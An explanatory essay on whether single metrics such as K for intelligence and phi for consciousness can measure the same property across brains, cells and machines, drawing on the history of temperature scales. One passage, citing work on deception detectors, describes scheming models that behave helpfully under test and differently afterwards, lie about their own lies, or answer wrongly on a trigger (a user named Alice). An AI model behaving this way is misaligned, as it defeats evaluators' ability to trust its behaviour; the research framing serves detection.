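# Single metrics for consciousness, intelligence, agency and deception across different kinds of system: warning signs and validation

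## What it means to measure one property in every kind of system

A cross-substrate metric is a single quantity that its proposers say measures the same property on the same scale in very different systems. A system's substrate is what it is made of and how it is built. Neurons, silicon chips, a single cell and an ant colony are different substrates. Researchers have proposed such metrics for consciousness, intelligence, agency, life and deception.

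In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) propose measuring an organism's intelligence by K, the number of powers of ten it saves, in time or energy, over a blind random search for the same goal. By their estimates, an amoeba crawling up a chemical gradient towards food scores about 2.2, and a flatworm regrowing its head in a barium solution that destroyed the old one scores about 21. They use a logarithm partly so that an amoeba, a flatworm and a vertebrate's cortex can go "on the same axis", though they give no figure for a cortex or for a person. If someone calculated a K of 30 for a person, would "amoeba 2.2, flatworm 21, person 30" rank the three by intelligence, as readings from a weighing scale would rank them by weight?

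Such a number is appealing partly because it would not take humans as the standard. Chis-Ciure and Levin object that judging every organism by criteria from the study of brains and animal behaviour assumes from the start that brains are the standard. They argue that scoring against chance favours no species. There is also a moral motive. Browning and Veit (2020), in *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness*, point out that many people consider consciousness necessary for moral status, so a way to detect it would bear on how we treat octopuses and crabs now, and perhaps machines later.

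In AI systems, behaviour may be misleading. Koch notes in *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness* (2026) that a program can imitate the outward signs of experience without necessarily having any. A model with its own goals might also act helpfully during testing and differently afterwards. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that a detector that did not need behavioural evidence would be very valuable here because, according to a common argument, a sufficiently capable scheming model would behave much like an honest one.

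### Three claims of different strength

Someone who says that K measures intelligence in every kind of system could mean any of three things.

In the weakest sense, measuring one property in every kind of system means that the formula gives a number for any system. Even this requires someone to first choose the system's units, the states those units can be in and the length of a time step, a choice called the graining. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, give examples for phi, a proposed measure of the quantity of consciousness. The unit might be a neuron whose state is "firing or not", or a whole population of neurons whose state is the number of spikes in some interval. K has the same difficulty. For a cortical circuit of ten thousand neurons and a million synapses, Chis-Ciure and Levin ask whether the random search should be over synaptic strengths,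 firing rates or entire sequences of spikes, and they concede that each choice changes K. So "applies to any system" tends to mean "applies once someone has picked a graining", and two people may pick different ones.

A stronger claim is that a system with a higher K is always more intelligent. Getting the expected order in a handful of cases is poor evidence for this, because ordering by body mass also puts the amoeba below the flatworm and the flatworm below the person.

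The strongest claim is that equal values mean equal amounts, so a K of 10 in a slime mould and a K of 10 in a piece of software would stand for the same quantity of intelligence. A perfect ordering of all systems would also settle this, since two systems with the same value would have to tie. But the evidence for an ordering usually comes from within one kind of system, or from pairs so far apart that nobody disputes their order, and neither is much help in judging whether a cell and a computer tie.

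A common unit also doesn't guarantee that values from different systems are comparable. In *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests*, van Rooyen (2026) works with brain recordings in microvolts and a language model's internal activations, which are numbers in arbitrary units. The two can't be converted directly, so van Rooyen compares how well rival statistical models predict each system's responses, measured in the same unit of information. This puts the comparison between rival models on the same terms in both systems, but as van Rooyen says, it does not make effect sizes comparable between the two. The same caution applies to K, whose unit is a power of ten in every system.

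### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced the standard terms for describing what information a set of numbers carries. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), he classified scales by which changes to the numbers preserve that information.

An ordinal scale records only order, so its values can be relabelled without losing information as long as the order stays the same. The usual example is the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which runs from 1 to 10. The step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. Stevens classed scales of intelligence as ordinal, along with grades of leather.

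On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the property, but the zero point is a convention. Celsius is an interval scale, and multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts it to Fahrenheit with no loss of information. Ratios of values on such a scale are meaningless. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out, an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30.

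A ratio scale has a true zero, and its units can be converted only by multiplying by a constant, as from inches to centimetres. Length, weight and temperature in kelvin are all on ratio scales. In kelvin, the same two objects are at about 333 and 303, a ratio of 1.1.

The flatworm's K of 21 is about nine and a half times the amoeba's 2.2. Without the logarithm, the raw savings are roughly two-hundredfold for the amoeba and 10²¹-fold for the worm, so the worm leads by a factor of several billion billion. Both versions put the worm first, and either is fine as a statement about search effort. But the search data don't show whether the amount of intelligence follows the raw saving, its logarithm or some other rising function of it. So even if the order is right, the figures so far support an ordinal reading at most.

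Temperature scales also show how a metric could order systems correctly within each substrate but fail between them. A measure that behaved like Celsius in brains and Fahrenheit in machines would rank brains correctly among themselves, and likewise machines. But a reading of 40 would mean a hot day in Celsius and a little above freezing in Fahrenheit, so any comparison of a brain with a machine would be worthless. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental attributes, call the condition that rules this out measurement invariance.

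### The score and the property

A construct is the property a researcher wants to measure, and a score is the number the procedure produces. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of the construct. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a valid test as one for which the attribute exists and variation in it causes the variation in the results. Both conditions are hard to meet across different kinds of system. For example, intelligence may not be a single attribute that an amoeba and a person have in different amounts.

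In *The Mismeasure of Consciousness*, Michel distinguishes accuracy, which is how close a measurement is to the true value of a quantity, from validity, which is whether the procedure measures the intended quantity. For example, a good bathroom scale measures weight accurately but has no validity as an intelligence test.

Even in humans who can describe their experiences, it can be unclear what a measure of consciousness measures. Michel's example is the Perceptual Awareness Scale, on which people rate what they saw in four steps: no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear image and a clear image. Experimenters read the ratings as levels of consciousness, but a low rating might instead mean that the person was fully conscious of faint or blurry content. Michel thinks every report on the scale can be read either way. If that is right, better instructions would make the ratings more consistent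 without showing what they measure.

### The circle that a new measure faces

The natural way to check a measure is to calibrate it by comparing its readings with cases whose value is known in another way. For a new measure, there may be no other way yet. Michel describes this as a circle in which good measurement procedures and good theories each require the other. Philosophers call this the problem of coordination.

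Circularity in a measurement can sometimes be resolved by measuring the same quantity in a second way. Suppose a physicist uses a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when they get hotter. The thermometer works only because mercury expands when it gets hotter, so the physicist seems to be assuming the result being tested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests calibrating the mercury thermometer against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which does not presuppose the law of thermal expansion. The two instruments can then be used to check each other.

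There is no agreed independent way to check an indicator of consciousness. Browning and Veit argue that finding a proposed indicator in people who are awake and conscious is not enough to validate it. Researchers must also show that it is absent where there is no consciousness, but to identify those cases they would already need a working indicator. In practice, they instead compare conscious with unconscious processing inside one person, for instance by flashing a picture so briefly between two others that the person does not notice it. They then assume that this contrast matches the one between beings that have experiences and beings that have none. Browning and Veit think this assumption is unjustified and probably wrong.

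According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), the philosopher Tim Bayne and colleagues argued in 2024 that the error rates of a consciousness test apply only to the population where they were measured, and that the test becomes less reliable as the target population grows more distant from that one. Shared ancestry and similar nervous systems give some reason to extend a test from humans to animals, but a language model has neither.

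Koch identifies two separate problems with applying an indicator of consciousness to machines. First, no artificial population comes with independently established labels of "conscious" and "not conscious", so nobody can calibrate an indicator on machines directly. Second, even if biologists validated an indicator perfectly in infants, animals and patients, they would establish its relation to consciousness only in living things. Using it on a machine requires assuming that the relation still holds in a different substrate, which Koch calls a bridge assumption.

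A reasonable reply, which Koch partly grants, is that other sciences managed without a perfect standard by comparing several partly trusted methods and improving them together. This may work to some extent in humans, but Mckilliam is less hopeful, arguing in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* that testing theories of consciousness and gradually refining measures of it both face serious challenges. The approach also needs at least some agreed cases to start from, and there are currently few for machines.

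Deception is hard to label, even though anyone can check whether a statement is false. Smith and colleagues are concerned with strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. To label an example as strategic deception, researchers must know what the model believes and what its goal is. Smith and colleagues describe a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. It may be trying to make Alice believe something, but it is more likely carrying out a trained response. Asking the model is not a reliable test, because a model that is keeping up a lie might lie about that too. Experimenters do have one advantage over researchers who study consciousness, because they can put the model in many slightly different situations and see whether its answers change as a deceiver's would. This gives them a partial second way to identify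 deception, but Smith and colleagues still find that researchers lack the confidently labelled examples a detector would need.

Another way out of the circle is to define intelligence as K, which leaves nothing to validate. The physicist Percy Bridgman took this line about physical quantities in 1927, and accepted that length measured by ruler and length measured by timed light pulses are then, strictly, two different concepts. Similarly, "the flatworm is more intelligent than the amoeba" would mean only that the flatworm saves more over random search, and would imply nothing about whatever else people mean by intelligence. Chis-Ciure and Levin do describe K as an operationalisation of intelligence, but they do not rest the case on definition alone. They say the concept should be judged by its empirical success, meaning how much prediction, control and new discovery it brings. That is a fair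 test of whether K is useful, but K could pass it without its values meaning the same thing in a worm and in a cortex.

### Proxies and approximations

When researchers can't measure a property directly, they measure something else in its place, and how the two are related matters a great deal. Barrett and colleagues distinguish approximations from proxies, a distinction they think researchers often blur. One quantity approximates another only if both are well defined and the difference between them can be bounded. A proxy is a一 substitute with no such bound.

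Their example of an approximation is using Newton's theory of gravity to calculate the path of a rocket. The result differs slightly from the most accurate path, which general relativity gives, and physicists can work out the largest possible difference between the two. Their example of a proxy is gross domestic product (GDP) as a guide to a country's standard of living. GDP is informative and easy to obtain, but no precise formula, even in theory, links it to the sum of people's wellbeing, so nobody can work out how far off it might be in a particular country.

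The same calculation can be an approximation to one thing and a proxy for another. Transfer entropy measures how much the past of one signal improves the prediction of a second signal. An estimate from two finite scalp recordings approximates the value that unlimited data would give, and under standard assumptions it converges on that value as the recordings get longer. The estimate is only a proxy for the information passing between the two underlying regions of cortex, because no exact mathematical relation ties the scalp signal to what the neurons transmit.

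The lack of a bound on a proxy's error matters more when a metric has to work across substrates than when it is used within one. People can come to trust a proxy within a population because it repeatedly agrees with other evidence, as GDP has to a degree among countries. But they have observed that agreement only in that population. In a new kind of system, the formula still gives a number, but there is no track record and no bound on the error. Barrett and colleagues, writing specifically about phi, argue that it has no defined value for a human brain, so the brain measures that some researchers present as approximations to phi can only be proxies.

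## Temperature, a quantity that does hold across substances

Physicists can measure the temperature of a cup of tea, an iron bar, the air in a balloon or the surface of a star on one scale, and equal readings mean the same thing in each. Proposers of cross-substrate metrics hope to achieve the same for minds. Scientists took about two and a half centuries to develop such a scale for temperature, from the first thermometers around 1600 to the 1850s. NYU's lecture notes *Inventing Temperature* follow the history in the philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 book of the same name.

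### From the hand to fixed points

People first judged temperature by touch. The earliest instruments, thermoscopes, had no numbers and showed only whether something had become hotter or colder, which gives an ordinal scale. People trusted thermoscopes because the readings mostly matched what they felt, but the instruments could also reveal errors in touch. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope gives the same reading throughout the lukewarm water. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which a new standard at first depends on an older, rougher one and later improves on it.

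To put numbers on a thermoscope, makers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that each workman used his own standard. Early proposals for fixed points included the hottest day of summer, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water a still hand could bear.

Freezing and boiling water became the standard fixed points for thermometers, although the boiling point is much less fixed than it looks. In 1812 Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 101.2°C in a glass vessel and 100.0°C in a metal one. Jean-André De Luc had earlier shaken a flask of water for four weeks to remove the dissolved air, and the water then didn't boil until 112.2°C. Henry Cavendish recommended holding the thermometer in the steam instead, which worked much better. But around 1880 John Aitken showed that steam in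 dust-free air can cool below its usual condensing temperature without turning to water. People using the steam point hadn't known that it seemed fixed because ordinary air is dusty.

### Thermometers that agree at 0 and 100

Suppose an instrument maker fills one tube with mercury, one with alcohol and one with water, marks each at the freezing and boiling points, and divides the space between into 100 equal parts. The three must agree at 0 and 100. The NYU notes give Chang's figures for what they read in between:

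| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

In a bath where the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol thermometer reads 44 and the water thermometer reads 26. All three put these five baths in the same order, but they space them differently. The mercury reading rises by the same amount from the second bath to the third as from the third to the fourth, while the water reading rises by 21 degrees and then by 31. The readings therefore support an ordinal scale, but they don't show which thermometer, if any, has equal intervals.

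Nobody could check a thermometer against the true temperature, because finding that temperature required a thermometer. De Luc mixed hot and cold water in known proportions and calculated what the temperature of the mixture should be. On his scale, where water boiled at 80, a mixture with a calculated temperature of 40 gave readings of 38.6 on a mercury thermometer, 33.7 on an alcohol one and 19.2 on a water one. De Luc concluded that mercury was the best liquid for thermometers. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton rejected this assumption in 1808 and thought the true temperatures of such mixtures were higher, while supporters of a rival theory of heat thought they were lower.

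The physicist Ernst Mach later took a more radical view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that there is no fact about which fluid expands evenly until people choose a standard fluid.

### Regnault's test

In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault found a way to rule out types of thermometer while assuming almost no theory of heat. He required all thermometers of one type to agree with each other, a condition he called comparability. A body has only one temperature at a time, so if thermometers of the same type give different readings for it, some of those readings must be wrong.

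Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed with each other. When an air thermometer stood at 350°C, mercury in crystal glass read 360.5 and mercury in ordinary glass read 354.0. Air thermometers were far more consistent. Regnault filled two of them with air at different densities, and their readings stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C. Some other gases didn't match air as closely. A thermometer filled with sulphur dioxide, then known as sulphurous acid, read almost three degrees lower than an air thermometer at about 320°C.

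A thermometer can pass this test and still be inaccurate. Air might expand the same way each time but unevenly as it warms, and two types of thermometer could each pass while disagreeing with each other. Comparability is a minimum requirement, but researchers can check it before they agree on a theory. K would have trouble meeting it, because its value for a piece of cortex depends on the search space a researcher picks.

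### Extreme cold and extreme heat

Mercury freezes at about −40°C. On an expedition in Siberia between 1733 and 1743, Johann Gmelin recorded −120°F (−84°C) without realising that the mercury in his thermometer had frozen. The reading was meaningless, but he could not have known this from the number alone.

In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured mercury's freezing point with a thermocouple, a junction of two metals that produces an electric current when heated. He had already checked the thermocouple against an air thermometer. The thermocouple gave −40.5°C, and six alcohol thermometers all came within half a degree of that, according to the NYU notes. Gas expansion, liquid expansion and electric current have little in common physically, so it would be surprising if thermometers based on them were all wrong by the same amount.

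The potter Josiah Wedgwood had less success measuring high temperatures. In 1782 he began measuring the temperature of kilns by how much small pieces of clay shrank in them. To connect his scale to Fahrenheit's, he used the expansion of a piece of silver, which he could compare with mercury at lower temperatures and with clay at higher ones. His conversion put the melting point of silver at 4,717°F, whereas the modern figure is about 1,763°F. It also wrongly put silver's melting point above copper's. The conversion depended on silver expanding at the same rate when red hot as when cool, which nobody had established.

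Wedgwood's critics used other methods, such as measuring how much ice a hot object melted or how much platinum expanded. Chang argues that each of these was as poorly established as the clay, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other. That agreement was loose, since most of their estimates for silver fell between about 1,680°F and 2,230°F, but two were as low as 1,000°F.

Chang proposes two conditions for extending a scale into a new range. Old and new instruments must agree where their ranges overlap, and the new readings must fit whatever people already mean by the concept in the new range. For instance, a kiln hot enough to melt copper should get a higher reading than one that isn't.

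### Kelvin's absolute scale

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, thought air thermometers had solved the practical problem. But in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848) he objected that their scale still depended on a particular substance, which made it an arbitrary set of reference points. He used Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines to avoid this dependence.

A heat engine takes heat from a hot body, turns some of it into work and releases the rest to a cold body. Carnot argued that the work a perfect engine gets from a given amount of heat depends only on the temperatures of the two bodies, not on whether the cylinder contains steam or air. In modern terms, if a steam engine could outperform a perfect air engine, it could drive the air engine backwards, and together they would move heat from the cold body to the hot one with no outside work, which never happens.

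Thomson's definition of 1854 uses this result:

T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

Q₁ is the heat that a perfect engine takes from the hot body, and Q₂ is the heat it releases to the cold one. If it takes in 400 joules and releases 300, the ratio of the bodies' temperatures is 4 to 3, whatever they are made of. So if the cold body is at 300 kelvin, the hot one is at 400.

More than one temperature scale can be independent of any substance. Thomson's 1848 scale was as independent as his later one, but it fixed the size of a degree so that a unit of heat passing down through any one degree would always produce the same work. Apart from the choice of unit and zero, the 1848 scale is the logarithm of the later one. It reads about 53 where the air thermometer reads 50, and it has no absolute zero because the coldest possible state is infinitely far down. Thomson changed the definition after James Joule convinced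 him that engines convert heat into work, and the new scale had the convenience of nearly matching the air thermometer. So even with temperature, scientists partly chose which intervals to call equal. The choice does little harm because a known formula converts one scale into the other.

Nobody can build a perfect engine, so Thomson and Joule had to put the new scale into practice indirectly. In theory, a thermometer containing an ideal gas would show absolute temperature exactly. A real gas cools slightly when forced through a narrow opening, while an ideal gas would not, so physicists can use the amount of cooling to calculate how far the real gas departs from the ideal. Thomson and Joule's corrections to the air thermometer, given in the NYU notes, are all less than half a degree between 0 and 300°C. In Barrett and colleagues' terms, an air thermometer is an approximation to absolute temperature,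 because physicists can say how far off it is.

### Why the scale holds

Temperature holds across substances mainly because any two bodies can be put in contact. Heat then flows from the hotter to the colder until they reach thermal equilibrium. As *Brain temperature* (2013) explains, the zeroth law of thermodynamics states that two systems in equilibrium with a third are also in equilibrium with each other. A thermometer can serve as the third system. If it gives the same reading in a steel block and in a tank of oil, no net heat should flow when someone lowers the block into the oil. This directly tests whether two very different things have the same temperature, and the prediction could turn out to be wrong.

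Different claims about temperature rest on different facts. Two bodies have the same temperature if they are in thermal equilibrium. If they are not, the direction of heat flow shows which is hotter. Thomson's definition gives the ratio of their temperatures.

Temperature also appears in many laws, including those for the pressure of a gas, the efficiency of an engine and the light from a hot object. Astronomers use the law for light to find the temperature of stars, which they can't measure with a thermometer, and physicists have tested the same law on heated objects in laboratories.

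These laws also allow independent checks. *Falsification and consciousness* (2020) describes how a physicist could predict a gas's temperature from the average energy of its molecules and compare the prediction with a thermometer reading. The paper contrasts this with experiments on consciousness, where the prediction comes from the state of a person's brain and the check is usually that person's own report, so the same physical system determines both. Measures of consciousness also don't converge as thermometers did. Michel notes that ratings on the Perceptual Awareness Scale correlate with how well people can tell stimuli apart, but give different results from confidence ratings and from people's bets on their own answers.

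### Where the concept strains

A poker with one end in a fire has no single temperature. Physicists can usually assign a temperature to each small part of an unevenly heated object, but even that may not work during an explosion. *Brain temperature* lists the conditions for a genuine temperature, including that the system settles into a steady state that doesn't depend on how it started. A living brain is far from equilibrium, so a "temperature" calculated from its activity would have to meet these conditions to be more than a metaphor.

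Absolute temperature can also be negative in some systems that have a maximum possible energy, such as a set of atomic magnets in a magnetic field. A system with a negative temperature gives heat to any system with a positive one, so it is the hotter of the two. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, when a system with a negative temperature comes into contact with one with a positive temperature, they don't settle at a temperature between their starting values. β, which is proportional to 1/T, does settle between its starting values. For example, if β starts at 1 in one system and −0.5 in the other and settles at 0.25, the corresponding temperatures, in suitable units, are 1, −2 and 4.

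Physicists have also disagreed about whether a body moving near the speed of light is colder or hotter than when it is at rest. *Relativistic transformation of temperature and Mosengeil-Ott's antinomy* (2016) argues that the answer depends partly on how one constructs the temperature scale. None of this affects comparing the temperature of a steel block with that of a tank of oil.

### Could mental properties follow the same path?

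Some psychologists think measures of depression or reading ability are now at the stage temperature measurement was at in the days of the thermoscope. *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (Sherry, 2011) credits the chemist Joseph Black's work around 1760 with making it possible to distinguish thermometers from thermoscopes. Sherry offers this history as a model for thinking about mental attributes.

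The psychologist Joel Michell argues that many mental attributes are ordinal by nature, so better instruments will never reveal equal intervals in them. Larroulet Philippi's *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?* (2024) examines Michell's example of a scale of independence in old age, which covers tasks such as climbing stairs, bathing and dressing. Michell thinks it makes no sense to ask whether losing the ability to climb stairs or to bathe is the larger drop in independence, because they are different kinds of loss.

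Larroulet Philippi replies that psychologists can treat an attribute as a hidden cause of a list of abilities rather than as the list itself, and a hidden cause might well be quantitative. He also notes that if independence were only the list, the scale wouldn't even be ordinal, because someone who can climb stairs but not bathe would be neither more nor less independent than someone who can bathe but not climb stairs. This problem is worse across substrates than among people, since a flatworm and a chess program share hardly any abilities.

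But the idea that there is a hidden quantity still has to be tested. Larroulet Philippi's example of how to do this is Charles Richter's 1935 work on earthquakes. Richter treated an earthquake's size as whatever caused the differences in seismometer readings after correcting for distance and other factors. He could check this idea because it implied that stations in different places should calculate the same size for the same earthquake. Larroulet Philippi thinks that tests this demanding are rare in the human sciences.

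Consciousness may not be a single quantity. The neuroscientist Anil Seth compares it to life rather than to temperature, according to SelfAwarePatterns' *Consciousness semanticism* (2022). Biologists study metabolism, reproduction and other processes without needing one number for how alive something is.

Even if mental properties are quantitative, they may have no counterpart to thermal equilibrium. A hot stone and cold water in contact reach a common temperature, but there is no known way to connect a brain and a computer so that they settle at a common level of consciousness. Contests might allow some comparisons of intelligence, as they do among chess players, but chess can't be used to compare a person with a flatworm, which can't play.

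The lack of a good theory of consciousness or intelligence doesn't show that measuring them is hopeless, because thermometers improved before anyone had a good theory of heat. Fahrenheit was working on his scale by about 1720. Decades later, calculations based on the theory that heat was a fluid still put absolute zero anywhere from about −520°C to −14,000°C, when it is really −273°C. But early thermometer makers could use thermal equilibrium without understanding it, by putting the thermometer in a bath and waiting for the reading to stop changing. Researchers comparing a brain with a machine don't yet have a comparable procedure.

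## Phi, the proposed measure of consciousness, and what it needs as input

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced integrated information theory (IIT) in 2004. Like Thomson's work on temperature, it aims for a definition that refers to no particular substance. The theory equates the quantity of consciousness in a system with phi (Φ), which depends only on how the system's parts affect one another. In principle, the parts could be neurons, transistors or anything else.

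### From experience to physical requirements

Most theories of consciousness start with the brain and try to reach experience. IIT starts with experience. In the current version of the theory, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, take it as given that experience exists and list five properties that they think every conceivable experience has. They call these axioms, and illustrate them with someone who wakes up and sees a bed and a white wall:

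- Intrinsicality: the experience exists for the person having it.
- Information: it is specific, since the wall is a wall and it is white.
- Integration: it is one whole, so the person doesn't experience the left side of the room separately from the right.
- Exclusion: it has definite borders, which take in the visible scene but not the wall behind the person's head.
- Composition: it has structure, such as the bed being in the room.

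Each axiom then becomes a requirement on the physical system. For example, integration becomes the requirement that the system affects itself in a way that separate parts could not. Albantakis and colleagues describe this step as an inference to a good explanation, so someone could accept all the axioms and still reject the physical requirements.

### From a table of probabilities to phi

Calculating phi requires one input, a transition probability matrix. This table gives, for each state the system could be in, the probability of every possible state one step later. To fill it in, someone has to put the system into each state and see what follows, because a system that is only observed may never visit most of its states.

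Suppose two units, A and B, are each either on (1) or off (0), and swap states at every step. If A is off and B is on (01), the next state is certain to be 10.

Version 4.0 first holds everything outside the system fixed. It then finds the next state that the current state specifies most strongly, using a quantity called intrinsic information:

ii = p × log₂(p / q)

Here p is the probability of that next state given the current one, and q is its average probability when all current states are equally likely. For the swapping pair in state 01, p is 1 and q is 1/4, so the intrinsic information is log₂ 4 = 2. The logarithm raises the score when the current state makes that next state more likely than average, and the p in front lowers the score if the system might go to several different states. A similar formula identifies the previous state that the current state specifies most strongly.

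The next step tests for integration by cutting connections and replacing the lost signals with random noise. If A no longer receives B's state, A's next state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the probability of reaching 10 falls from 1 to 1/2. The loss is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1. The calculation considers every way of dividing the system and finds the division with the smallest loss relative to the number of connections cut. The system integrated information, φₛ, is the loss from that division, measured for causes or for effects, whichever is smaller. If some division makes no difference, φₛ is zero and the system doesn't count as a single entity.

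Many overlapping sets of units can have a positive φₛ, but according to the theory, only the one with the highest value of these is conscious. In one of Albantakis and colleagues' examples, three units together score 0.13, but two of them score 0.17 on their own, so the third is left out.

Finally, the calculation identifies every subset of units within the winning set that has its own irreducible cause and effect, which the theory calls a distinction, and every overlap between these causes and effects, called a relation. Together they make up the cause-effect structure, which is meant to determine what the experience is like. Phi is the sum of the integrated information of all the distinctions and relations. One five-unit network has 21 distinctions, 4,760 relations and a phi of 10.79. When Albantakis and colleagues switched one unit off, phi rose somewhat. When they instead disabled the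 unit so that it was stuck off, phi fell to 3.31. The results differed even though the units were in the same states both times, because phi also depends on what each unit could have done.

### A simpler measure, worked by hand

An early version of the measure is much easier to calculate. Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, measured the information a whole system generates beyond what its parts generate independently. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, show that the average of this over all states, taken as equally likely, is:

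φ = I(whole now; whole next) − sum of I(part now; part next)

I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The table shows the formula applied to the swapping pair and to a second pair in which each unit copies its own state.

| System | Whole | A alone | B alone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping pair | 2 bits | 0 | 0 | 2 bits |
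| Self-copying pair | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Swapping pair, two steps taken as one | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

In all three rows, the present states of both units determine their next states, so they provide 2 bits of information. In the swapping pair, each unit's next state comes from the other unit, so the units taken separately provide none of the 2 bits. In the self-copying pair, each unit's next state comes from its own present state, so the units taken separately provide both bits.

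The last row shows the same swapping pair, recorded every second step instead of every step. After two swaps each unit is back in its original state, so it looks as if it had copied its own state, and the score falls from 2 to 0 even though the pair itself hasn't changed. If the observer recorded every third step, the score would return to 2.

Tononi and his colleagues have since changed the definition substantially. The 2008 version compared probability distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Version 3.0, from 2014, used the earth mover's distance, roughly the work needed to reshape one distribution into another. Version 4.0 uses the intrinsic information described above, and its phi is a sum over a whole structure. In *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, Hanson and Walker (2023) calculate that the swapping pair, which scores 2 on the early measure,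 has a phi of 1 in version 3.0.

### Maximising over grainings

IIT's proponents address the problem of the time step by requiring the calculation to cover every possible graining and use whichever gives the highest φₛ. For the swapping pair, single steps would give a higher φₛ than double steps, so single steps would be the right description.

In a brain, the units could be anything from atoms to neurons to whole regions, and the time step could be anything from microseconds to minutes. Albantakis and colleagues choose the units and time step that give the highest phi, and justify this by the principle that "what exists is what exists the most".

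This rule is better than leaving the choice to each researcher, as K does, because two people who follow it should get the same answer. But it makes the calculation enormous. Hanson and Walker estimate that version 3.0 needs about 13ᵐ elementary steps to analyse a system of m units at a single graining, or about 10³³⁶ steps for the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Albantakis and colleagues accept that a full analysis is possible only for idealised systems of a few units.

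A quantity can be well defined even if nobody can calculate it, so being unable to calculate phi is not by itself an objection to the theory. The more serious problem is that the theory takes a maximum over all grainings, which requires every graining to have a value.

### Systems with memory

A transition table has one row for each present state, so it can describe a system only if the present state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. Such a system is Markovian. If earlier states also affect those probabilities, the system has memory and is non-Markovian.

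Memory can appear just because a description leaves something out. Suppose someone records only unit A of the swapping pair. A's next state is B's current state, which is A's previous state. So they can predict A's next state from its previous state, but not from its current one.

Barrett and Mediano argue in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined* (2019) that even one graining with memory makes a system's phi undefined. They cite evidence of memory in brains at many levels, from scalp recordings to currents through channels in cell membranes. Barrett and colleagues base their claim that phi has no defined value for a human brain on the same argument, restated in April 2026 against version 4.0.

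Barrett and Mediano's example is a random walk, a number that goes up or down by 1 at each step with equal probability. Suppose an observer records only whether the number is above some threshold. If it is one above, it has a 50% chance of dropping back at the next step, but if it is further up, it can't drop back in one step. The table needs a probability that a number above the threshold will stay above it, but this depends on how far up the number is, which the observer hasn't recorded.

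Because this walk has no ceiling, the observer can't treat every position above the threshold as equally likely and calculate an average, which would be possible if there were a ceiling. IIT assumes equal likelihood elsewhere, but infinitely many positions can't all be equally likely. Their probabilities must add up to one, and they would add up to infinity if each had the same positive probability, or to zero if each had zero probability.

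Continuous quantities without firm limits, such as the voltage across a neuron's membrane, raise the same problem. Dividing the voltage into a finite number of levels gives a table, but someone has to choose how many levels. If the two swapping units exchanged a voltage instead of an on/off state, the early measure would give 4 bits with four levels and 20 bits with 1,024 levels, and it would keep rising as the levels got finer. Noise would stop the rise in a real circuit, but Barrett and colleagues point out that IIT's quantities may not always stay finite, in which case there would be no maximum to take.

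Barrett and colleagues also say that nobody has computed phi for any real physical system. Published values are for small model networks that, unlike networks of neurons, update in discrete steps, have no memory and consist of units the modeller assumes to be indivisible.

### Possible replies

One reply is that nature has no memory and only appears to because our descriptions of it are incomplete. Kearney (2026), in *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, reports that recent formulations of IIT distinguish fundamental causal events, which they model as Markovian, from their physical manifestations, which may not be Markovian. Kearney thinks this keeps the theory consistent but doubts it would persuade sceptics. The distinction would also mean that even complete recordings of neurons might not supply the table that phi needs.

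Another option is to exclude any graining with memory. This would need justification from the axioms, and it would rule out the descriptions of the brain that neuroscientists normally use. A third option, proposed by Kleiner and Tull in 2021, is to use whole future trajectories as well as the next state. Barrett and colleagues reply that the calculation would still require predicting one part of the system without knowing the state of another, and there is no single way to do that in a system with memory.

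Barrett and Mediano suggest that the only solution may be to define phi from the system's structure at one instant, without past or future states. That would considerably change the theory, which is about causes and effects. Albantakis and colleagues ask whether their assumption of discrete, finite units conflicts with current physics, and list such a conflict among the ways the theory could turn out to be wrong.

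### More than one value of phi

Even for a small, fully specified network, version 3.0 often gives more than one value of phi. For each group of units, the calculation has to select a core cause, the set of units whose past state the group constrains most irreducibly. Several sets often tie for the highest score but have different probability distributions, so phi can depend on which set is selected.

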